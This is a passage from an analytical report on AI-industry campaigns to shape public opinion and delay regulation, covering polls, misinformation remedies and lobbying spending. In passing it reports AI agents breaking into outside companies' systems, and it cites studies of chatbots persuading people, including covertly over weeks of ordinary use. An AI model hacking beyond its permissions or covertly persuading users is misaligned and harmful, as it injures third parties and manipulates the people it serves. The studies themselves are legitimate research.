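The gap does not show how much of the damage balanced reporting did, since many people may never have heard the 97% figure. To isolate the effect of balance, Weatherall and colleagues replaced their propagandist with a well-meaning journalist, who was the policymakers' only source of information. Each round, the journalist reported one result in favour of each treatment, reusing an old result if one side had no new one.

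Even-handed reporting never left policymakers better informed than reporting two results picked at random, and it often left them much worse informed. Unlike the propagandist, the journalist only slowed policymakers' progress towards the truth, because the results in favour of the better treatment were stronger on average. A delay can be enough for an industry that wants to put off a rule. From 1949 to 1987 American broadcasters had to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, and the tobacco industry used that requirement to demand airtime for research that favoured it.

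Balanced coverage misleads audiences on some questions but not others. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so a programme can interview one worried researcher and one sceptic without misleading its audience. It would mislead them by giving equal time to the false claim that SB 1047 would have jailed developers for honest mistakes.

### Flooding

King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, found that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year, which mainly praised China, the Communist Party's revolutionary history and other symbols of the regime. The posts avoided controversial subjects and rarely argued with the government's critics, although observers had long suspected the government of hiring as many as two million people to do so. The researchers worked from leaked emails,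 according to Harvard Magazine's *Fake social media posts aim to distract*, and most of the writers were government employees. King and colleagues infer that the aim was to distract the public and change the subject.

The evidence about what the Chinese government posted is much stronger than the evidence about why it did so. A count of posts also cannot show whether they distracted readers. The Chinese government censors social media as well as flooding it, whereas when a company or political group floods an open network, its critics can keep raising the subject and journalists can expose the flood.

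Changing the subject can be easier than winning an argument, and this is the point most likely to carry over to AI campaigns. Leading the Future's allies changed the subject on a small scale when they attacked Alex Bores over his work at Palantir instead of his AI bill. The fake accounts that defended Nvidia instead argued about chip exports and insulted opponents. If they influenced anyone, it was more likely through repetition than distraction.

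AI has made it easy to produce large amounts of material, as the automated news site Acutus showed, but almost nobody read Acutus. Attention is still scarce, and a flood of material can't distract people who never see it.

### Remedies

Clear corrections have some of the largest measured effects in countering repetition. In an exploratory analysis, Ye and colleagues compared ways of telling people, around the time they first read a statement, that it was false. Corrections at the end of the reading session reduced the effect of repetition by 1.12 standard deviations, reversing it, so that people rated repeated falsehoods as less true than new statements. Signs that the source was unreliable reduced the effect by 0.73 standard deviations. Simple labels had no reliable effect. Each estimate rests on at most 16 results, so the ranking could easily change.

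A correction also requires someone who knows the truth and can reach the reader quickly. People can check a claim about what a bill says, but they can't yet check a forecast about whether AI will escape human control.

Inoculation avoids this problem by teaching people to recognise a misleading technique, such as passing off someone from an unrelated field as an expert, before they encounter it. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* found that exposing such techniques reduced their influence in messages about climate change. An inoculation about AI could prepare people for cherry-picked surveys from either side without taking a position on how dangerous AI is. It would do harm if it taught them to dismiss every researcher whom an industry often quotes.

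Telling people how far scientists agree is a natural response to climate misinformation, because the agreement is real and the public underestimates it. Campaigners cannot do the same for catastrophic risk from AI, because an honest message would have to report how widely experts disagree, which may leave people as uncertain as before. The approach suits narrower questions better, such as whether criminals already use AI-generated media to defraud people.

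Journalists can do something similar in each story through weight-of-evidence reporting. They find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tell the audience, while still mentioning the other view. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* cites earlier studies in which newspaper articles written this way limited the damage from misleading reports. A story about AI would need a separate judgment of the evidence for each risk.

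Naming the sponsor is the remedy most relevant to the paid influencers, but the evidence for it here is indirect. In the experiments on unreliable sources, researchers told people that a speaker's statements were false, whereas a sponsor's name shows only that someone had an interest. Even for unreliable sources, the results are mixed. Hassan and Barber cite work in which repetition still raised belief after researchers told people not to trust the source, and Ye and colleagues note that the benefit may depend on whether people remember the source when they judge the claim. A viewer who sees "paid for by Build American AI" in April may remember only the warning about China by November.

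Disclosing the sponsor would also do little against selective sharing unless readers learned what the sponsor had left out. In the example with three studies, the reader changed their mind because of the total number of studies, 20, not the sender's name. If AI developers had to list every safety test they run, including those with awkward results, readers would know the total. To make selective sharing harder in the first place, Weatherall and colleagues also recommend funding a few large studies instead of many small ones, or having scientists pool small studies before they publish.

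Jiang and colleagues give simpler advice: repeat what is true and avoid repeating what is false. This is hard to follow when rebutting a claim, because a rebuttal usually restates it. When Scott Wiener denied that developers would go to jail for honest mistakes, he could hardly avoid mentioning jail. But explicit corrections have a large effect, which suggests that he was right to answer, as long as he made it obvious to readers that the claim was false.

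## Has public opinion about AI risk changed?

Americans' concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, before the largest American campaigns began, and has since held steady or risen, depending on the survey question. Republicans have become less concerned and Democrats more concerned, which the steady average doesn't show.

### Repeated polls

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 52% were more concerned in June 2026 and 9% were more excited. In 2021 the figures were 37% and 18%. Almost all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, soon after ChatGPT made AI famous. Since 2023, concern has risen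 from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fallen from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Two other polling series changed more in the past year. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. Quinnipiac University asks people whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% said it would do more harm, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The figure was 53% in September, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

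Pollsters began asking about regulation more recently. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026) covers two surveys, taken four months apart, in which about two-thirds of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

| Series | Answer | Latest sample | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 3,488 | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
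| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 3,270 | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | Not given | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Gallup | I trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 3,270 | 31% (2025), 27% (2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 1,320 | 65% (February–March 2026), 68% (June–July 2026) |

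Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares surveys from these four pollsters and Ipsos and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. He notes that Pew's 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, so comparisons with that first year are slightly less reliable.

All five pollsters chose their respondents at random. Roser left out polls of people who sign up online, because such polls can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed.

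There is no comparable trend for catastrophic risk. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned. In March, YouGov, which surveys volunteers, had found that 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. These figures don't reliably measure a change in concern, because the questions differed. YouGov asked about any technology and about actual extinction, whereas a person can agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival and still think the chance is tiny. Quinnipiac also asked its question during a burst of warnings from inside the industry.

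The public's distrust of AI companies is clearer. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 86% wanted developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43% of adults thought rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, while 9% thought they would mainly protect the public. This distrust gives sponsors a good reason to deliver their message through lifestyle influencers.

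When Annenberg asked in early 2026 which government should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and a third were unsure. People can want Congress to lead without wanting it to stop the states from regulating, though a campaigner could cite the 52% as support for pre-emption. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, only 16% of likely voters would have barred states from regulating AI. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its figure needs some caution too.

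### Republicans and Democrats

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2026, they were seven points less likely than Democrats to be. Both groups include independents who lean towards the party. Most of the figures below come from three Pew Research Center publications, including *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) and *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

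| Answer | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| | 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| | 2026 | 49% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

Republican concern about AI fell by ten points in three years, and the change of president explains this better than industry campaigns aimed at conservatives do. Nine of the ten points had gone by June 2025, two months before Leading the Future launched and well before the influencer campaigns of 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, Republicans also replaced Democrats as the party more confident in the government's ability to regulate AI, as one would expect after a Republican took over the White House. The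 Washington Times (2026) likewise links the parties' diverging views of AI companies to the administration's promotion of AI and deregulation. However, the administration was also campaigning for AI, so its influence on Republican voters may be an effect of a campaign too.

Democratic and Republican voters also moved apart over climate change. On AI they are still only partly divided, and the size of the gap depends on the question. In a September 2026 poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). That 24-point gap is more than three times the gap on Pew's question about concern.

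A poll the same month found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. But *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans in the poll were about equally likely to say that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Most Republicans also wanted more regulation. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little rose from 53% to 58%, though a change that small in a group of about 500 people could be due to chance.

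### Comparisons with China

David Sacks argued that donors' money had created Americans' fear of AI, based partly on polls showing far more optimism about AI in China. But people who are optimistic about AI may still want it regulated. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and American donors can hardly have produced the support in China.

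The Jamestown Foundation reports the same combination in a survey of students at elite Chinese universities, 80% of whom thought AI would do more good than harm and only 6% of whom opposed government regulation of it. These students are not representative of the country, and people in China may be cautious when answering questions about their government. "Regulation" may also mean something different to someone who trusts the state to direct the technology.

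Pessimism about jobs is common outside the United States too. In a survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

### Do arguments about China and innovation work?

Many polls have asked voters to choose between safety and speed. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that in March 2025, 62% wanted strict rules even if they slowed innovation, while 20% preferred fewer rules. The firm's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that voters also preferred regulation to keeping America's lead over China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten favoured a careful approach and two in ten favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

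The sponsors of the China argument are appealing to a concern that voters do have. In 2025, Gallup found that 79% of respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, though people still preferred safety rules that slowed development. Most voters rank the competition below safety when a pollster makes them choose.

Answers to a forced-choice question depend heavily on how the pollster describes each side, as the opposite results of the two SB 1047 polls showed. Such questions also cannot show whether hearing an argument changes anyone's mind. To test that, researchers have to show the argument to a randomly chosen group and compare their answers with everyone else's.

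*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report, describes an early test of this kind, in which researchers gave Americans different messages about an AI arms race with China. Most had little effect, but one cut support for investing in military AI by 27%. The experiment concerned weapons, so it only roughly indicates how people would react to the claim that a safety law helps China.

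*Governing Artificial Intelligence* used a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between imaginary sets of rules with randomly varied features, to estimate how much each feature mattered. On average, people in all seven countries preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. Neither political ideology nor trust in technology firms made a difference to general support for regulation, but support was higher among people who thought AI was very risky and among those who knew more about it. The experiment shows what people prefer when presented with both goals, but it did not test whether weeks of advertising for one goal would change their preferences.

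Warnings can also change opinions. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found that Americans who were told about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more likely to support strict oversight, and even a complete stop to AI development. Among people who weren't told, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a stop. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe likewise raised people's ratings of that risk.

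Real events may persuade people more than famous names do. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which a consultancy tested arguments for regulation. In the first round, which cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, participants treated catastrophic risk as conjecture. In the second round, the consultants replaced the names with an account of a recent AI incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Focus groups are small and participants were not randomly assigned, so the difference could partly reflect who took part in each round.

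None of these studies tested the advertisements and videos that the campaigns actually used, and one-off experiments tend to overstate what a campaign can do. Two studies of other political subjects show by how much:

- In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), human persuaders moved people's attitudes by 7.3 percentage points straight after a conversation. Five to ten months later the effect was 0.4 points, too small to tell from zero. An AI persuader's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9.
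- In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open conversation with a chatbot moved views on universal basic income by 0.36 standard deviations. When a chatbot tried to slip the same case into people's ordinary use over eight weeks, it had little effect, perhaps because persuasive conversations were rare.

An influencer's video from April may therefore have stopped affecting opinion by the November elections. A campaign against a particular bill is easier, because its effect only has to last until the vote.

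### Why the trend cannot settle the matter

Annenberg ran one survey before Build American AI's influencer campaign began in April 2026 and another after, and 1,241 people answered both. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to +7.2). A large drop in support for regulation is therefore very unlikely.

But the surveys cannot show what would have happened without the campaign. If the year's other events would have raised the figure by eight points on their own, a campaign that cancelled five or six of those points would have succeeded, and the survey results would be the same as they are now.

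Several things were increasing concern about AI. AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, senior people at AI companies issued warnings, and groups that favour regulation spent heavily on their own messages. Fear for jobs was also growing. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. On a similar question, the Quinnipiac University Poll recorded a rise from 56% to 70% in less than a year.

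Opinion changed most sharply on data centres. Opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's surveys, and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country did not rise over the same months. People can object to a data centre because of noise or electricity prices without having a view on catastrophic risk, so hostility to the industry is a poor measure of belief in that risk.

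To isolate a campaign's effect, researchers would need to compare people who differ only in whether they saw it. A sponsor could allow this by advertising in randomly chosen cities and letting independent pollsters survey residents of cities with and without the ads.

### Concern and priority

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in early summer 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues. That group is more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

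AI seems much more pressing when pollsters ask about it alone. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Both results can be right, since people can call an issue urgent without ranking it above others, but the 6% is the better guide to how people will vote.

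Voters who do care also lack an obvious party to choose. In the September poll that Labow describes, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but that had not given the Democrats a clear advantage.

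The public's knowledge of AI is also weak. In a summer 2026 survey of 5,154 volunteers, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that when they judged 12 statements about AI, they got 48% right on average. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but they scored only 49%. People who misjudge basic statements about AI are unlikely to notice when an advertisement misdescribes a bill.

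A campaign can therefore succeed without making anyone less afraid of AI. It can keep voters' attention on other subjects, as Think Big tried to do with its advertisement about Palantir and ICE, or persuade people who want regulation that a particular bill is bad. Polls on general concern about AI would not measure either effect.

Heavy spending can also draw attention to the issue. Axios reported in June that industry-backed groups had made AI more visible to voters by trying to influence the debate. Jain expects voters to care more about a danger once they see it in their own lives, and compares AI with abortion, where polls did not show how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

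## Did the campaigns delay regulation?

Lobbying in Brussels probably helped weaken parts of the AI Act, and false claims about SB 1047 helped soften that bill before its veto. There is less evidence that the other campaigns affected regulation, and nobody has traced a vote on a law to an influencer's video or an automated news site.

The table compares the main campaigns against regulation.

| Campaign | Sponsor | Main claim | False? | Sponsor hidden? | What became of the law |
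|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2023–2026 | Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, European firms | The rules stifle innovation | Too vague to judge | No, but many requests were confidential | In force, with high-risk rules delayed by 12 to 16 months and some duties weakened |
| SB 1047, 2024 | a16z, Y Combinator | Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Yes | No | Vetoed; the narrower SB 53 became law a year later |
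| Pre-emption of state laws, 2025–2026 | Large technology companies, Build American AI, the White House | 1,000 state bills create a patchwork of rules | Misleading | Build American AI hid its donors | Congress had not pre-empted state laws by early December 2026 |
| Advertisement against Alex Bores, 2026 | Leading the Future | He built and sold technology for ICE | Disputed | Partly, behind the name Think Big | The RAISE Act was already law, in a weaker form |
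| Lifestyle influencers, 2026 | Build American AI | Chinese AI threatens American jobs and privacy | Selective | Often | No known effect |
| Acutus, 2025–2026 | A vendor of Leading the Future, which denies having known | The site does "independent reporting" | Yes | Yes | No known effect |
| Posts on the AI OVERWATCH Act, January 2026 | Unproven | Democrats sponsored the bill | Yes | Unknown | Trump had approved the chip sales a day before the posts began |
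| "Hoax" campaign, September 2026 | Trump administration | Fear of AI is a hoax | Almost certainly | No | The Senate safety bill had not passed by early December |

Companies gained the most from their lobbying on the AI Act, where they made their requests under their own names and made few claims that anyone could prove false. The operations that hid their sponsors best have no known effect on any law.

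### Three routes to inaction

A campaign can stop a law by confusing the public, so that voters don't ask for the law. It can also persuade or pressure officials directly, or use election money to make politicians afraid to support it.

The same claim can influence both voters and officials. In *Beyond formal politics*, Heinrich uses the term "epistemic business power" for companies' efforts to shape what policymakers, experts, the media and the public believe. Y Combinator, for example, put its false claim about jail in a letter to legislators, who could act on it even if no voter read it.

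In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked policy experts which of these methods the industry was using. They define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and is against the public interest, so lobbying that leads to a good law does not count.

Researchers held 17 interviews with experts, mostly Americans, in January and February 2024. In 15 of them, experts mentioned agenda-setting, such as companies telling officials that regulation would make America lose an arms race with China. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, influence through the media in seven, and donations and gifts in four. One expert mentioned flooding officials with information. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they know far more than the officials do.

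These answers point mainly to direct influence on officials. But the experts were reporting what they had noticed, which may differ from what changed policy, and they were interviewed before the veto of SB 1047 and before Leading the Future existed. Most of them did not think the industry had captured American AI policy yet. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using rules to hurt competitors, which a16z accused large companies of doing with SB 1047.

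### What would have happened anyway?

EU lawmakers would probably have postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for a while even if no company had asked, because the technical standards were late. Lobbying is a more likely cause of the changes that weakened the Act, such as the clause that lets providers judge their own systems' risk.

Companies may also have contributed to the delay in the standards. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed, an employee of a European think tank, suggested that some companies could be deliberately delaying the bodies that write them. Nobody has published evidence for this suspicion.

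Rivalry between countries also worked against the Act. Experts told Wei and colleagues that lobbyists in Europe appealed to national interests to get easier rules for local firms.

Newsom might well have vetoed SB 1047 without the false claims, since he was already wary of over-regulation and the bill also had honest critics. There is better evidence that the claims influenced the August 2024 amendments, and little sign that they turned the public against the bill.

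The veto postponed developers' duty to publish their safety plans until SB 53 became law a year later. California still does not require the yearly outside audits that SB 1047 would have imposed.

The campaigns' effect is hardest to judge in Congress, because most bills fail there even when no one campaigns against them. By October 2026, at least 99 bills related to AI had been introduced in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Some opposition to bills came from people who wanted stronger rules. Tech Times reports that unions and consumer advocates joined House Democrats in opposing the Great American AI Act, which would freeze state laws. The industry's demand for pre-emption may therefore have delayed federal rules by making them harder for Democrats to accept, even if no company intended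 that.

The change of president in January 2025 mattered too. A president with other views could have refused to sign the order against state AI laws, however much companies spent. But this cause overlaps with the industry's influence, because several of Leading the Future's main backers also donated to Trump.

Of the three routes, election money has the least certain effect. Most of the advertising against Bores came too late to explain why the RAISE Act became weaker, but politicians had reason to expect such spending much earlier. In 2023 a16z announced that it would fund like-minded candidates and oppose those who wanted to "kill America's advanced technological future". One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If the threat stopped some legislators from proposing bills, that effect may have begun almost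 two years before Leading the Future existed.

Many people also had their own reasons to go slowly on regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would come under pressure from AI companies and from every profession that AI threatens, including teachers, lawyers and doctors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush depend on the dominant companies for expertise, which makes regulatory capture more likely.

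Some left-wing critics of the industry were also sceptical. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. They suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because the companies are spending money so quickly. These arguments may be wrong, but legislators would have heard them even without a campaign to sow doubt.

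### What companies spent on lobbying

Spending on direct persuasion rose quickly in 2025 and 2026. The table draws on Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* for 2025. For 2026 it uses POGO's count and four other reports:

- Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026)
- Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026)
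- Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)
- Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*

| Period | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Washington lobbyists' income from AI-related work | Almost $130 million |
| October–December 2025 | The same | $37.2 million, up 38% in a year |
| January–March 2026 | 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations | $20 million |
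| January–March 2026 | Anthropic | $1.6 million |
| January–March 2026 | OpenAI | $1 million |
| April–June 2026 | Anthropic | Nearly $2 million |
| July–September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | About $7.5 million, up nearly 60% in a year |
| July–September 2026 | Meta | $5.9 million |

The figures overlap, so they cannot be added together. The totals for whole companies also include lobbying on subjects other than AI, which matters most for Meta. Still, spending has clearly risen. POGO reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had spent about $37 million on lobbying since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026. That works out at around $6 million a quarter in 2026, up from a little over $2 million a quarter in the previous two years.

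More lobbying does not necessarily mean less regulation. Companies lobby harder when lawmakers are about to act, and some ask for rules. Anthropic's lobbying in the spring of 2026, for example, covered AI safety standards and export controls. Supporters of regulation also spend money on elections. Public First spent far more to elect Bores than Leading the Future spent to defeat him, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, was wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

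Election spending was on a similar scale. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations before the midterms from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million, including money from both sides of the dispute.

### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers a reason why private lobbying might work better than a loud campaign. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he argued that when the public is paying little attention, company managers get the rules they want, more through skilled lobbying and legislators' deference than through campaign donations. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes him as writing that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue.

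Several of the AI cases fit this pattern. In Europe, industry won a clause that lets providers judge their own systems' risk, and few voters are likely to have heard of it. When European lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules in 2026, they also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, an easy subject to understand. In the United States, the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws lost 99–1 after governors and attorneys general from across the country attacked it.

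The theory also suggests that a loud campaign can backfire. Bot Mutiny reports that Bores said the spending on his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections. Their opponents also spent heavily on the subject. Tech Oversight found only two advertisements by Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. In 2026, by some estimates, campaigns spent $60 million on advertisements about AI and holding technology companies to account.

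Objections to data centres near people's homes, and not only the super PACs, made people notice AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Companies can also win fights that get a lot of public attention. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes a Swiss vote on an inheritance tax. Business associations helped turn opinion against the tax by saying it would kill small and medium-sized firms. Opponents of SB 1047 said much the same about start-ups. But Swiss businesses were united against the tax, and Culpepper thinks divided industries lose influence because governments can play companies off against one another. AI companies are divided, and *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) traces the election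 spending to competing visions within the industry.

Few voters rank AI among their most important issues, and even fewer will follow an argument about the definition of a safety component. Those who follow the news may hear mostly from companies. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of New York Times coverage in which technology companies supplied 67% of the quotations and civil society groups 6%. If Culpepper is right, companies have more to gain from shaping the AI Act's unfinished technical standards than from more election advertising.

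### How AI differs from tobacco and climate change

Cigarette and oil companies disputed findings that most of the relevant scientists accepted. AI experts broadly accept that fraud and other present harms are real, but they disagree about catastrophe. That disagreement may explain why a legislator hesitates over catastrophic risk, but not why one would deny that criminals use AI to defraud people.

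Cigarette makers' internal documents showed what the companies knew and intended. Private papers have also emerged in several of the AI cases, but they mostly contain requests to officials. None shows a company publicly denying a danger it believed was real. This is weak evidence of innocence, because the most damaging tobacco files stayed secret for decades.

AI also changes much faster than cigarettes or the climate. A health warning written in 1966 still fitted the cigarettes on sale 20 years later. A 16-month delay in regulating AI can span several generations of models, so a short postponement may do more harm than it did with tobacco. But this speed supports the companies' argument that lawmakers who write technical details into law early will soon have to rewrite them.

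Unlike the cigarette makers, Anthropic and OpenAI say their own products might one day contribute to a catastrophe, which makes it hard for the industry as a whole to deny the danger. But Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company's warnings therefore don't reliably predict how it will lobby on a particular bill.

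Finally, the people who warn about AI have rich backers, some of them inside the industry. Anthropic helps fund Public First's network, whereas no cigarette maker of the 1950s paid for a campaign for stricter smoking rules. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that by August 2026 super PACs on both sides were also spending on state elections. A state legislator who proposes an AI law can now expect well-funded support as well as opposition, though much of the money on both sides comes from people with a stake in AI companies.
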